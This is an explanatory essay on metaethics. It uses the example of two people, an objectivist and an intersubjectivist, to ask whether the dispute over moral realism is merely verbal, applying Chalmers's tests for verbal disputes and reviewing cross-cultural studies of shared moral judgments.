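# Intersubjective and objective moral facts, and whether the dispute over moral realism is merely verbal

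## Objective, intersubjective and subjective moral facts

Moral realism is a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what people are doing when they make moral claims and whether anything makes those claims true. Realists hold that people who make claims such as "slavery is wrong" are trying to describe facts, and that some of these claims are true. Many realists add that the facts are objective, meaning that slavery would be wrong whatever anyone thought or felt about it. Other philosophers agree that the claim "slavery is wrong" is true, but trace the wrongness to moral reactions that human beings share, which are feelings or attitudes towards acts and people, such as approval, guilt or outrage.

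The two camps can condemn the same acts, feel the same revulsion and accept the same psychological explanation of that revulsion. They may then seem to differ only over the word "realism", which one camp reserves for facts independent of human feeling and the other applies more freely. Whether the dispute is merely verbal depends on what each camp believes about the facts, whatever it calls that belief.

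Suppose Ana and Ben come across some teenagers tormenting a dog for fun. Both are horrified and step in, and both say afterwards that gratuitous cruelty is wrong. Each thinks this is true, not a matter of personal taste, and that the teenagers would be mistaken to deny it. But they disagree about what makes it true. Ana, an objectivist, thinks the act is wrong because someone made an animal suffer for nothing, regardless of how people feel about cruelty. Ben, an intersubjectivist, agrees that people are reacting to the suffering, but he thinks it makes the act wrong only because human beings, given the way they are, recoil from such acts.

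### Three kinds of truth-condition

Sayre-McCord (1986), in *The Many Moral Realisms*, sorted moral theories by the conditions they set for a moral claim to be true. Such a truth-condition is subjectivist if it has to mention an individual, and intersubjectivist if it has to mention a group's capacities, conventions or practices. If it has to mention neither, it is objectivist.

Each kind has uncontroversial examples outside ethics. "Maria is in pain" is true because of the state of Maria's mind, so its truth-condition is subjectivist. "Parking here is illegal" is true because of the laws in force in some society, so its truth-condition is intersubjectivist. Claims about electrons or mountains are objectivist. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, Richard Joyce illustrates two of these kinds with a single diamond, which is made of carbon and worth $1000. If everyone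 believed that it was not carbon, they would all be wrong, but if everyone thought it was worth more than $1000, it would be worth more.

The price is still a fact. A buyer can be unaware of it, discover it, or lose money by ignoring it, and no single person can change it by taking a different view. Ben thinks wrongness is a similar kind of fact, except that it depends on how human beings react instead of on a market.

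Philosophers have defended all three kinds of moral fact. Thomas Hobbes held the simplest form of subjectivism, that people who call something good are talking about its relation to their own desires. Sayre-McCord objects that two people seem able to agree that a thing is good whatever each of them wants, whereas on Hobbes's account they would be talking about different things, since each would be talking about their own desires. Subjectivism need not tie value to the speaker. The philosopher R. B. Perry thought that a thing has value if anyone takes an interest in it, and according to ideal observer theories, value depends on what one perfectly placed observer would approve of.

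The anthropologist Ruth Benedict gave a blunt version of intersubjectivism in 1934, when she wrote that morality is "a convenient term for socially approved habits". If Benedict were right, a moral objection to the approved habits of one's own society would make no sense, and a survey could establish what is good. Sayre-McCord describes two ways to improve on this, both of which allow a whole society to be wrong about something. One makes moral truth depend on the best coherent justification for a community's practices, so that a particular practice can fail the standard that the rest support. The other makes it depend on what suitably idealised people would agree to under specified conditions, as social contract theories do.

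Ben's view is of the same kind, but it relies on the word "capacities" in Sayre-McCord's definition. For him, the wrongness of cruelty depends on a capacity for horror that he takes human beings to share. A village may have dulled that capacity, but he does not think its customs could make cruelty right, or that anyone agreed to make cruelty wrong.

Objectivists think this gets the order of explanation backwards. W. D. Ross, whom Sayre-McCord quotes, called it "a strange reversal of the natural order of thought" to say that admiring an action makes it good. Ross thought that people admire an action because it is good, and that it would be good even if nobody admired it. G. E. Moore went further, claiming that a beautiful world is better than an ugly one even if no human being could ever see either.

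One complication affects Ana directly. Her reason for condemning cruelty is that it causes suffering, and suffering is a state of mind. Had the victim been a child instead of a dog, the truth-condition would have mentioned a person, and on a strict reading of Sayre-McCord's definition Ana would no longer count as an objectivist. That cannot be what he intends. He notes that objectivists allow some duties to turn on people's states of mind, so long as the duties have their ground in something that does not. Moore, too, put affection and the enjoyment of beauty among the most valuable things there are, and remained an objectivist because he thought their value independent of anyone's attitude to them. So an objectivist is someone who holds that some moral claims are true, and that what makes them true includes no one's attitudes or conventions *towards the thing judged*. The child's pain may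 figure in what makes the cruelty wrong. Disapproval of the cruelty may not. (Philosophers have had trouble making this line exact, but it is clear enough for Ana and Ben.)

### Minimal and robust realism

Two further views deny that there are any moral facts. Expressivism, the best-known form of non-cognitivism, is the view that people who make moral claims are voicing attitudes instead of describing facts. A. J. Ayer compared "stealing money is wrong" to saying "stealing money!" in a tone of disapproval. Error theory is the view that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts, but that none of their claims is true, much as an atheist thinks that believers mean what they say about God and are mistaken. The best-known error theorist, J. L. Mackie, thought that moral claims could be true only if there were objective values, and that there are none. Ana agrees with him on the first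 point but thinks that objective values exist.

By Sayre-McCord's definition, an intersubjectivist like Ben is a realist if his account of moral claims succeeds. Realism about any subject, on this definition, is the view that the claims in question, taken literally, are true or false and that some of them are true. Sayre-McCord deliberately leaves out objectivity, and concludes that "Realism is not solely the prerogative of objectivists". A definition that required independence from minds would make it impossible to be a realist about minds, yet a philosopher who says that people feel pain is surely a realist about pain. It also doesn't seem anti-realist to say that human practices make some acts illegal.

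Joyce begins from an older usage, on which a realist about something holds that it exists objectively. Anti-realism then covers non-cognitivism, error theory and non-objectivism, his term for the view that moral facts exist but depend on minds. This puts Ben in the same group as Ayer and Mackie, which is odd because Ben believes in moral facts and can claim to know some of them. Joyce makes the same point about non-objectivists in general.

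Joyce takes two terms from Gideon Rosen to keep the two usages apart. Minimal realism denies both non-cognitivism and error theory. It holds that moral claims are true or false and that some are true, whatever makes them true. Robust realism adds that the moral facts are objective. Cuneo's *Moral Stance-Independence* explains this further demand roughly as the claim that a full account of some moral facts would mention no one's attitudes, actual or counterfactual. Ben therefore could not meet it by appealing to the reactions people would have instead of the ones they do have.

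| View | Moral claims purport to state facts | Some are true | Minimal realism | Robust realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressivism | No | No | No | No |
| Error theory | Yes | No | No | No |
| Subjectivism | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intersubjectivism (Ben) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Objectivism (Ana) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When Joyce writes "moral realism" without an adjective, he means the robust kind. Sayre-McCord's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026), defines the term by the minimal theses and notes that some accounts add more. Ben is therefore an anti-realist according to Joyce's entry and at least a candidate for realism according to Sayre-McCord's. Sayre-McCord reports that philosophers are divided in the same way. Many realists think that making moral facts depend on us changes the subject, while others who consider themselves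 realists take some views of this sort seriously as defences of realism. Dunaway, in *Realism and Objectivity*, adds that "realism" and "objectivity" are philosophers' terms of art, which makes it hard to show that anyone is misusing them.

Sayre-McCord does not count every intersubjectivist as a realist. He thinks that an account of moral claims supports realism only if it captures what those claims literally mean, and that simple versions of intersubjectivism fail to do this. "Cruelty is wrong" does not seem to mean that our society disapproves of cruelty. He charitably reads anyone who proposes that meaning as wanting to replace moral language with something else, which they would have little reason to want unless they had already given up on moral claims as they stand. He therefore says that subjectivism and intersubjectivism are *usually* anti-realist positions in ethics, though not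 in psychology or law. He leaves open that more sophisticated versions might capture what moral claims mean. So to qualify as a realist even under Sayre-McCord's generous definition, Ben must show that human reactions are part of what makes an act wrong in the ordinary sense of "wrong". Under Joyce's definition, he could show this and still be an anti-realist.

### Shared by everyone, true for everyone, independent of everyone

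People who say that morality is "universal" or "objective" may mean any of three different things: that everyone shares certain moral reactions, that moral truths hold for everyone, or that moral truths hold independently of everyone.

Suppose every human being found spinach disgusting, for biological reasons that no upbringing could change. This would still be a matter of taste, and a joke in Enoch's *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, borrowed from Christine Korsgaard, helps to show why. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The remark is silly because he is relying on a dislike he wouldn't have if he liked spinach. But a woman can sensibly say she is glad she didn't grow up in the Middle Ages, because she would have believed, falsely, that the Earth was at the centre of the universe. The truth about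 the Earth doesn't depend on what she believes. The spinach remark would be just as silly if all of humanity hated spinach and made it together. Objective truths, in Enoch's phrase, hold "independently of what we think or feel about them", and a taste still depends on what we feel even when everyone shares it.

Mackie had made the point about values in general. In *Ethics* (1977) he observed that people might agree in valuing something even if valuing were just something they do, with nothing further to back it up. Such values would be intersubjective, but "intersubjectivity is not objectivity". Objectivity does not guarantee agreement either, since the Earth went round the Sun even when hardly anyone believed it.

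Relativists and absolutists disagree about whether moral truths hold for everyone. Relativists say that a moral claim is true or false only relative to some individual or group, so that John may speak truly when he says "stealing is wrong" while Jenny, in the same words, says something false. Absolutists deny this. In *Moral Objectivity and Moral Relativism*, a short supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce argues that this distinction is independent of the one between objective and non-objective facts. Tallness is relative, since the same man can be tall for a man and short for a professional basketball player, yet thinking him tall or short does not make him so. In ethics, a relativist could accept objective facts by holding that different duties bind different castes and that this is simply how the universe is. Absolutism is also possible without objectivity. If "X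 is good" meant "Caesar approves of X", goodness would depend entirely on one man's mind, but the claim would have the same truth-value no matter who made it or where.

Agreement does not settle whether a claim is absolute, either. If everyone liked sugar, and "sugar is nice" meant only "I like sugar", then everyone who said it would speak truly, but each about their own taste. The claim would be relative even though no one disagreed. Specialists also confuse objectivism with absolutism. Joyce notes that many psychological studies of whether ordinary people are moral objectivists seem to have measured whether they are absolutists.

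Ben's theory resembles the Caesar example with humanity in Caesar's place. On his theory, the same facts about human reactions determine whether the claim that gratuitous cruelty is wrong is true, no matter who makes it. This makes Ben an absolutist, because he can say that cruelty is wrong for everyone, including people who enjoy it. An intersubjectivist of Benedict's kind, who ties moral truth to the habits of each society, cannot say this so easily. Ben also believes that nearly all human beings share his horror at cruelty, a psychological claim that could turn out false. Ana may accept that claim, and she too thinks that cruelty is wrong for everyone, but she rejects his view that the horror helps to make it wrong.

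## The argument that only the word "realism" is in dispute

Suppose Ana and Ben are talking after rescuing the dog. Ben says he is a moral realist because he thinks it is true that cruelty is wrong and that people who deny it are mistaken. Ana says he isn't one, because he thinks human feelings help to make cruelty wrong. A friend points out that they agree about the dog, the teenagers and human nature, and concludes that they must be arguing about the word "realism".

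The friend's argument has three premises:

1. Ana and Ben agree on all the facts about how human beings react to cruelty.
2. They agree on the moral verdicts. Both think that the teenagers acted wrongly, and that it is true that they did.
3. If two people agree on everything they can say without using a contested word, they disagree only about the word.

The friend concludes that Ana and Ben disagree only about the word "realism". This is the verbal-dispute argument.

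The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. Premise 3 is about people who agree on *everything* they can say without the word, but premises 1 and 2 cover only human reactions and moral verdicts. The argument needs the further assumption, here called the completeness assumption, that reactions and verdicts are all Ana and Ben can discuss without the word. But they also have views about what the feelings have to do with the wrongness, which neither premise covers. The assumption is easy to grant without noticing because most everyday moral arguments are about whether an act was wrong or how people feel about it.

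### Where opponents would object

An objectivist could reject premise 1 if it covers the causes of people's reactions as well as the reactions themselves. Ana accepts what Ben says about who feels horror at cruelty and how strongly. But she may think that people came to feel this way partly because they noticed that cruelty is wrong, much as they came to believe that the Earth is round partly because it is. If Ben thinks that evolution and upbringing fully explain the horror, he and Ana agree about the reactions but not about their causes. Premise 1 would also be false if Ben were arguing with a psychologist who thought that horror at cruelty was rare, since they would have an ordinary factual disagreement.

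If an error theorist took Ben's place, premise 2 would be false. She may hate cruelty as much as Ana does, but she denies that the teenagers acted wrongly. As Joyce points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also denies that they acted permissibly, since she thinks no claim of that sort is true. David Lewis, whom Joyce quotes, suspected that even this disagreement might come down to how strictly one speaks. He thought Mackie was right strictly speaking, because nothing could meet the conditions for being a genuine value. Loosely speaking, the name "value" could go to something that met them imperfectly, and Lewis thought the choice between speaking strictly and loosely was "mainly a matter of temperament".

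If Ben were an expressivist, premise 2 would look true, because he would say "cruelty is wrong" with as much conviction as Ana. But if he were voicing an attitude and she were describing a fact, they might agree on the sentence without sharing a belief. Other philosophers would reject premise 3 because they think some words, perhaps including "wrong", are so basic that people can disagree about how to apply them without having other words to state the disagreement.

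Ana's simplest reply is to accept all three premises and reject the completeness assumption. Ben should reject that assumption too if he thinks his theory includes a truth about wrongness that Ana has missed.

### Support for the argument

The argument works for some pairs of people. Foster and Schroeder (2022), in *Defining Moral Realism*, imagine a conversation between Jen and Mark, who both accept that "wrong" just means "fails to maximize happiness". Mark thinks that this makes moral realism true. Jen, following Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, thinks that it doesn't, because she reserves "realism" for views on which values are objective in their own right, not some other kind of fact under another name. Foster and Schroeder say that Jen and Mark are having "no disagreement at all". But unlike Ana and Ben, Jen and Mark agree about what wrongness is, so the friend needs a further argument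 to reach the same conclusion about Ana and Ben.

Foster and Schroeder also help explain why philosophers get confused about the label. People usually define "realism" to exclude the rival views they have thought of, and then someone thinks of a new one. After Mackie proposed his error theory, for instance, realists had to add that some moral claims are actually true. More recently, Stephen Finlay has argued that the property people pick out with a moral word varies with the context, and usually depends on their attitudes or desires. Yet in most contexts the property itself does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Finlay calls this view realist, and it fits definitions of realism that Enoch and Michael Rea had published, though Foster and Schroeder expect that both would want to exclude it. They conclude that nobody can permanently fix the meaning of "realism", and that nobody needs to, provided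 the people in a given conversation share enough assumptions to work out what they disagree about. If they are right, confusion over the label is normal, and is poor evidence that the dispute is merely verbal.

Joyce is as impatient with the label as Ana and Ben's friend is. He compares quarrels over whether some philosopher is a "moral realist" to quarrels over whether a gallery installation is "art", and calls such quarrelling "as tiresome as it is fruitless". He says the terms serve as badges of honour or as abuse. But he also asks what of real consequence depends on the debate, which suggests he doesn't think it is only about labels.

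Gideon Rosen came closer to the completeness assumption. In 1994 he wrote that every attempt to say exactly what is at issue over objectivity had failed, leaving "ultimately nothing in the neighborhood to discuss". People compare moral thinking to exploring a country or to making a sculpture, and these metaphors feel very different. If Rosen is right, Ana and Ben differ only in which metaphor they prefer. Joyce thinks it would be premature to give up, since many philosophers who believe in moral facts still define their position by contrast with realism. This is weak evidence, because they could all be under the same illusion. A better answer to Rosen would be to state the disagreement without metaphors.

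The argument also appears in online discussion, sometimes with a comparison to chess. People invented the rules of chess, but given those rules, it is true that bishops move diagonally. Two people might agree that morality is like this but differ over whether to call it "real". One uses the word for fear of sounding like someone who thinks that anything goes, and the other avoids it for fear of sounding like a mystic. But Ana does not think that morality is like chess, and many people who call themselves realists would say the same.

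An exchange from June 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell the two situations apart. A post called *Debate*, on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), defended robust realism. One commenter replied that there are facts about which actions would best satisfy a given set of values, and was happy to call these "a form of objective moral facts". But the commenter thought that all that lay behind them was "the fact that (luckily) most of us share similar core values".

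The disagreement described so far could be only about how to use the word "objective", but one of the post's examples raises a separate question about reasons. The post describes a person who wants to eat a car, knowing that it will hurt and bring no enjoyment, and argues that this person has a reason not to eat it. The commenter thinks that all reasons depend on one's goals, and so could agree only if eating the car would frustrate some other goal the person has. If it wouldn't, the commenter would have to reject the post's claim that the person has a reason not to eat the car, and that disagreement can be stated without the word "objective".

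### Sayre-McCord on what is at stake

Sayre-McCord calls the debate between realists and anti-realists "deep and important", while admitting that it has little to do with moral verdicts. He notes that both sides can say that the Nazis were bad, and even that they were *really* bad. Anti-realists work hard to show that they can say everything a decent person would say, so one should expect the two sides to agree on verdicts whether or not their debate is verbal. He thinks the debate bears on what exists, what people can know and what moral claims mean, and also on how one understands moral disagreement and how much importance one gives to moral reflection.

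This helps Ana less than it seems to, because Sayre-McCord is contrasting people who think that some moral claims are true with expressivists and error theorists, and Ana and Ben both think that some are true. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article adds that realists disagree about what in the world makes moral claims true, and Ana and Ben's disagreement is of this kind.

One of Sayre-McCord's reasons for thinking the debate important does apply to Ana and Ben. He suggests that the debate may even affect our happiness, if we desire things because we think they have value rather than think they have value because we desire them. He cites Mark Platts, who held that people often desire a thing only because they believe it is desirable independently of their desiring it, and that they stop desiring it when they lose that belief. If Platts was right, accepting Ben's theory could change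 what a person wants, whereas renaming Ana's theory would not. But this is a claim about psychology, and Ben may reasonably doubt it.

### What makes a dispute verbal

Testing the friend's argument requires an account of what it is to disagree only about a word. *Verbal Disputes*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, begins with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? James answered that it depends on what "going round" means. If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, he does. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he doesn't, because the squirrel always faces him. Once people see this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

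On a common definition, a dispute is verbal if the two sides use the same sentence to make different claims, and neither denies what the other is claiming. Chalmers calls such disputes narrowly verbal, and thinks the definition leaves some cases out. Suppose both sides use "go round" to mean whatever other English speakers mean by it, and English speakers mean just one thing. Then one side asserts what the other denies, but the mistake is about English, and the argument is as pointless as before. Chalmers therefore defines a *broadly* verbal dispute as one that arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression. Similarly, a survey of philosophers might show that Ben had been misusing "realism", but Ana would learn nothing new about cruelty from it.

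Chalmers also allows for partly verbal disputes, which arise partly from a disagreement about meaning and partly from one about something else. Agreement can be verbal as well, when people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. This could be a problem for premise 2. If Ana and Ben meant different things by "wrong", their agreement about the teenagers would be partly verbal, and the friend would have overestimated how much they have in common.

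Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it. Two people could agree that a man is circling an animal but argue over "the man goes round the squirrel" because one thinks the animal is a mouse. Their dispute would not be verbal, even though the sentence is the same as in James's story. Likewise, Jen and Mark have a verbal dispute over "moral realism is true", but if Ana and Mackie used those words to mean that there are objective values, their dispute would be real. So it makes little sense to ask whether "the realism debate" is verbal without saying who is debating.

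Whether a dispute is merely verbal also depends on which sentence is in dispute. When Ana and Ben argue over "Ben is a moral realist", the friend is right that only the word is in dispute, because they agree about what Ben believes and are only deciding what to call it. They may still disagree about whether what Ben believes is true.

Chalmers's lecture slides *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress* give a quick test for whether a dispute is only about a word, which is whether the parties would still disagree if they agreed on what the word meant. People who agree on the meaning of "planet" will agree about whether Pluto is one, but people who agree on the meaning of "killed" may still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy. If Ana and Ben both take "moral realism is true" to mean minimal realism, both will accept the sentence. If they both take it to mean robust realism, Ana will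 accept it and Ben will reject it, so agreeing on the word does not always end their disagreement.

A dispute can be pointless without being verbal, so the friend can't show that the rest of the argument is verbal by answering that Ana and Ben would both have rescued the dog anyway. Chalmers gives the example of two people arguing over whether the number of odd digits in the first 10^100 digits of pi is odd. The answer could make almost no difference to anything, but they can't find it by deciding how to use words.

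### Taking the word away

People often cannot say exactly what they mean by a word, so Chalmers recommends a test that doesn't require them to, called the method of elimination. The parties stop using the contested word and any obvious synonyms, then look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. This disagreement must be part of the original one and must not itself be verbal. If they find such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal. If they can't, the dispute was wholly verbal, unless they have run out of words for the subject.

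Chalmers applies this test to the dispute over whether people could have free will if earlier events determined everything they did. If the two sides stop using the term "free will", they may find that they disagree about whether such people could be morally responsible for their actions. Or they may agree that the people would be responsible enough for some purposes but not enough to deserve retributive punishment. In that case, they had probably been arguing about how much responsibility people need to count as having "free will".

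Ana and Ben can do the same. They give up "realism", "real" and "really", and also "objective", since Ana uses it in much the same way. They keep "wrong". They then try out some sentences:

- "Gratuitous cruelty is wrong." Both agree.
- "Nearly all human beings recoil from it." Both agree.
- "Philosophers should keep the word 'realism' for views like Ana's." They disagree, but this doesn't count. It is about the word they have given up, and Chalmers excludes disagreements that matter only because they bear on how to use the word.
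- "Part of what makes cruelty wrong is that human beings recoil from it." Ben agrees and Ana does not.

The last sentence looks like what they need. As a rough check on whether such a disagreement is part of the original one, Chalmers asks whether settling it either way would settle the original. Suppose the original dispute was over "wrongness is real". Ben says it is, and Ana says it would not be if Ben's theory were true. If Ana persuaded Ben that human revulsion does nothing to make cruelty wrong, both would call wrongness real. If Ben persuaded Ana that it does, she would stop calling wrongness real, but Ben would not. They would then agree about what makes cruelty wrong and differ only over the word, as Jen and Mark do. This mixed result suggests the dispute is partly verbal.

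For disputes about what something *is*, Chalmers has a variant he calls the subscript gambit. The parties replace the contested word with two new ones, one for each side's definition, and see whether they still disagree. He applies it to physicalism, roughly the view that the properties described by a completed physics fix everything else. Some physicalists also require that none of these properties be mental, and others do not. If the two sides call their versions "physicalism1" and "physicalism2", it is hard to find anything they still disagree about except which version matters more or better fits how people use the word "physicalism".

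Ana and Ben can replace "real" with "real1", meaning independent of human reactions, and "real2", meaning fixed by the reactions that human beings share.

| Claim | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness is real1 | Yes | No |
| Wrongness is real2 | No | Yes |

If the friend were right, Ana's and Ben's answers would match in both rows. The friend could bring their answers closer by weakening the definition of "real2" to require only that humans share a reaction to whatever is wrong. Ana could accept that cruelty meets this condition. But she would still say that wrongness is real1, and Ben would still deny it.

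People who try the gambit sometimes object that it leaves out the main question, whether being real1 or being real2 is what makes something *really* real. Chalmers replies to objections of this kind that once people agree about everything else, it is hard to see what they could be asking, except how others use the word or how they ought to use it. Ana and Ben can set that question aside, and they would still disagree about whether wrongness is real1.

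The friend's one remaining good reply is that "independent" and "fixed" may be as ambiguous as "real". Chalmers accepts that this can happen, and says to repeat the test on the new words. Joyce shows that "goodness depends on Mary's approval" could mean that a thing is good if and only if Mary approves of it, if and only if she would approve of it in certain circumstances, or if and only if it *merits* her approval. If we replace Mary with humanity, Ana would reject the first two readings but might accept the third, since she thinks that cruelty merits horror. So Ana and Ben need to ask something more specific than whether wrongness is "independent".

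### Four questions that do not use the word

At least four such questions remain, and an intersubjectivist might agree with Ana on one but not on another.

- **Does wrongness depend on the reactions, or the reverse?** Both think that cruelty is wrong and that people recoil from it. The question is whether it is wrong partly because people recoil, or whether recoiling is the right response because it is wrong.
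- **Would cruelty stay wrong if human beings came to approve of it?** Ben already says that a village could not make cruelty right by getting used to it. But suppose that the whole species changed, so that nobody had the capacity for horror that he relies on.
- **Do moral facts help to explain the reactions?** Someone who knew everything about the dog's pain, human evolution and how children learn to care about animals might have a complete explanation of why Ana and Ben were horrified. Or the explanation might still lack something, namely that what the teenagers did was wrong.
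- **Do moral claims bind people who lack the reactions?** Suppose that one of the teenagers feels nothing when the dog howls, and would feel nothing however long he thought about it. Ana and Ben both tell him that he ought to stop. They still have to say whether he has any reason to, apart from not wanting to get into trouble.

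## How far human moral reactions are shared

All four questions presuppose that human beings share some moral reactions. Ben's theory depends on this more than Ana's does. If a whole society cheerfully tormented dogs, Ana could say that its members were mistaken, but Ben would have to ask whether human beings do recoil from cruelty. The verbal-dispute argument also depends on shared reactions, though less directly. Its first premise is only that Ana and Ben agree about how people react, and they could agree that people react in very different ways. Ben's theory would then give him no reason to accept the verdict he shares with Ana, and the second premise would be in doubt.

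People can share a moral reaction in several ways. They may accept the same general rule, such as not hurting animals for fun. They may reach the same verdict on a case, for instance that these teenagers acted wrongly. They may rank conflicting values the same way, as when rescuing the dog would mean defying a village elder. Or they may have the same feeling, such as horror, anger or mild distaste. People can share one of these without the others. Two villages might both teach children to be kind to animals, though only one thinks this includes dogs. A vet and a farmer might both say the teenagers acted wrongly, though only the vet is upset. Ben's theory is about the feeling, but most of the evidence is about rules and verdicts.

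### Rules that most societies praise

John Locke claimed in 1690 that almost every moral rule was slighted and condemned by some whole society. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems people face in cooperating. Contrary to Locke's claim, this theory implies that every society should praise certain cooperative acts. The researchers looked for seven: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property.

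They searched an archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' written accounts of particular peoples, for passages about morality in 60 societies. The societies came from a stratified random sample designed to cover the regions of the world. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs, of which 761 showed whether people thought one or more of the seven kinds of behaviour good or bad. These paragraphs yielded 962 observations, and in 961 of them people thought the behaviour good. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific island people, who admired a man for stealing openly because it showed he feared no one. Seven other paragraphs showed the Chuuk approving of respect for property.

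Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies. They listed words associated with each value, such as "clan" for family and "mediator" for fairness, and had a computer count them in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. They used the counts to predict which values a human reader would have found in each society.

| Value | Found by readers, 60 societies | Predicted from words, same 60 | Predicted from words, all 256 |
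|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |
| Family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Group loyalty | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Bravery (word lists add generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |

The low figure for fairness does not mean that most societies reject it. Ethnographers recorded moral attitudes only when they happened to notice them, and Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive. They also counted fairness only where people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute, which left out much praise for sharing.

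The larger survey adds less than its size suggests, because the computer produced many false positives. In the original 60 societies, it flagged 110 of the 138 paragraphs in which readers had found a moral attitude to family, but also 469 in which they had found none. Word counts cannot distinguish praise from blame either. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but argue that the computer probably made similar errors in all the societies, so the values are about as common in the other 196 as in the original 60.

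Both surveys are evidence that people in very different societies praise some of the same things, but they provide much less evidence about what the shared rules require. Readers could count a bare mention of "property rights" as approval, and the rule against theft needed to cover only members of one's own group. Curry and colleagues also report that societies varied in who could own what, and that people could sometimes own other people. A society that allows slavery and one that forbids it could therefore both count as respecting property.

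Some of the passages that Alfano and colleagues read for themselves look like exceptions. One ethnographer reported that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and admire healers instead. Another reported that Bedouin thought stealing an enemy's cattle was something to be proud of. The researchers suggest that in such cases one of the seven values has outweighed another, as when courage counts for more than property. They may be right, but a Bedouin raider and the owner of the cattle could both value courage and property, weigh them differently, and so disagree about whether the raid was wrong.

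Cruelty is not among the seven values. In a comment published with the 60-society study, the psychologist Paul Bloom guessed that a person who punched a stranger in the face would be held to account anywhere in the world. Curry and colleagues replied that people judge harm by its context, condemning an assault but approving of punishment and self-defence. *The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing* (2026) is closer to Ana and Ben's case, since neither Bloom nor Curry and colleagues were discussing dogs. It studied 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In all six countries, the moral standing people gave a being was most strongly related to how sentient, or capable of feeling, they thought it was. This suggests that people in all these countries would see the dog's capacity to suffer as morally relevant, though it doesn't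 show that they would be horrified.

### Verdicts on the same story

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) gave the same stories to 322 people in ten societies to find out whether they would reach the same verdict. Eight were small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders, and two were Western, one of them in Los Angeles. The stories were about someone who struck another person, poisoned a village well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the person acted on purpose or had a motive, and in others the person acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. Participants used five-point scales to rate how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment and what others would think of the person.

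Across the ten societies taken together, a bad intention or motive made the odds of a judgement one point more severe about five times higher. But the effect was largest in the two Western samples, and there was no significant overall effect among the Himba, herders in Namibia, or on the island of Yasawa in Fiji. Even for poisoning a well, intention made little or no difference in some places. However, people in almost every society judged a blow much less harshly if the person who struck it was acting in self-defence or needed to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire.

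The samples were small. If the stories were evenly spread, only about sixteen people in each society judged the version of the well-poisoning with a bad intention or motive, and about sixteen judged the version without. More fundamentally, the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that "bad person" or "on purpose" meant the same thing in every language. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, on the website Cognition and Culture, he suggested that the Yasawans had pointed to the middle of the scale because they thought that was the proper way to answer. He added that the theft in the story took place among strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know one another. Barrett replied that some or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories, which is a large concession. But Sperber's suggestion about the scale can't be the whole explanation, because the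 same Yasawans used the scale to excuse self-defence.

Work in Madagascar shows how easily an outsider could misread such answers. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes people who seem to ignore intention when they talk about incest. They expect disaster to follow even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community must help repair the damage. Yet they also understand that a couple who didn't know are less to blame. Astuti and Bloch conclude that people are thinking about both who is to blame and what such an act means for society. A questionnaire might record a disagreement with Londoners about blame when the Malagasy were answering about the act's meaning for society.

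Some differences are harder to explain away as misunderstandings. In *Morality of mentality and culture* (2026), Wormley, Moon and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that American Protestants, unlike American Jews, judge immoral thoughts as harshly as immoral actions. They also found that Americans generally condemned such thoughts less than people of the same religion in other countries did.

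*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports evidence that people condemn a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities say it was acceptable. Ben wants to say that cruelty is just as wrong in a distant village as in his own street, so he can't simply infer how wrong an act is from how strongly people actually react to it. He may have to appeal to the reactions they would have if they were better informed or more impartial.

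The trolley problem gives clearer evidence of agreement and disagreement over the same case. A runaway railway car is about to kill five people. In the Switch version, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the car saves them only because the body of the person on the side track stops it. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the car is to push a large person into its path. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 website visitors. Averaged across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

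Countries strongly agreed about which sacrifices are easier to accept, but this leaves plenty of room for disagreement about whether to make them. In the average country, people were split almost evenly over pushing someone off the footbridge. Countries also differed in how readily people accepted a sacrifice in any of the three cases, and people in China and Japan were much less accepting than people in the United States. The participants were volunteers, and of the roughly 20,000 who gave details about themselves, 75% were men and 75% were under 32. If young men who choose to answer moral dilemmas online are similar everywhere, the study may overstate how much their countries agree.

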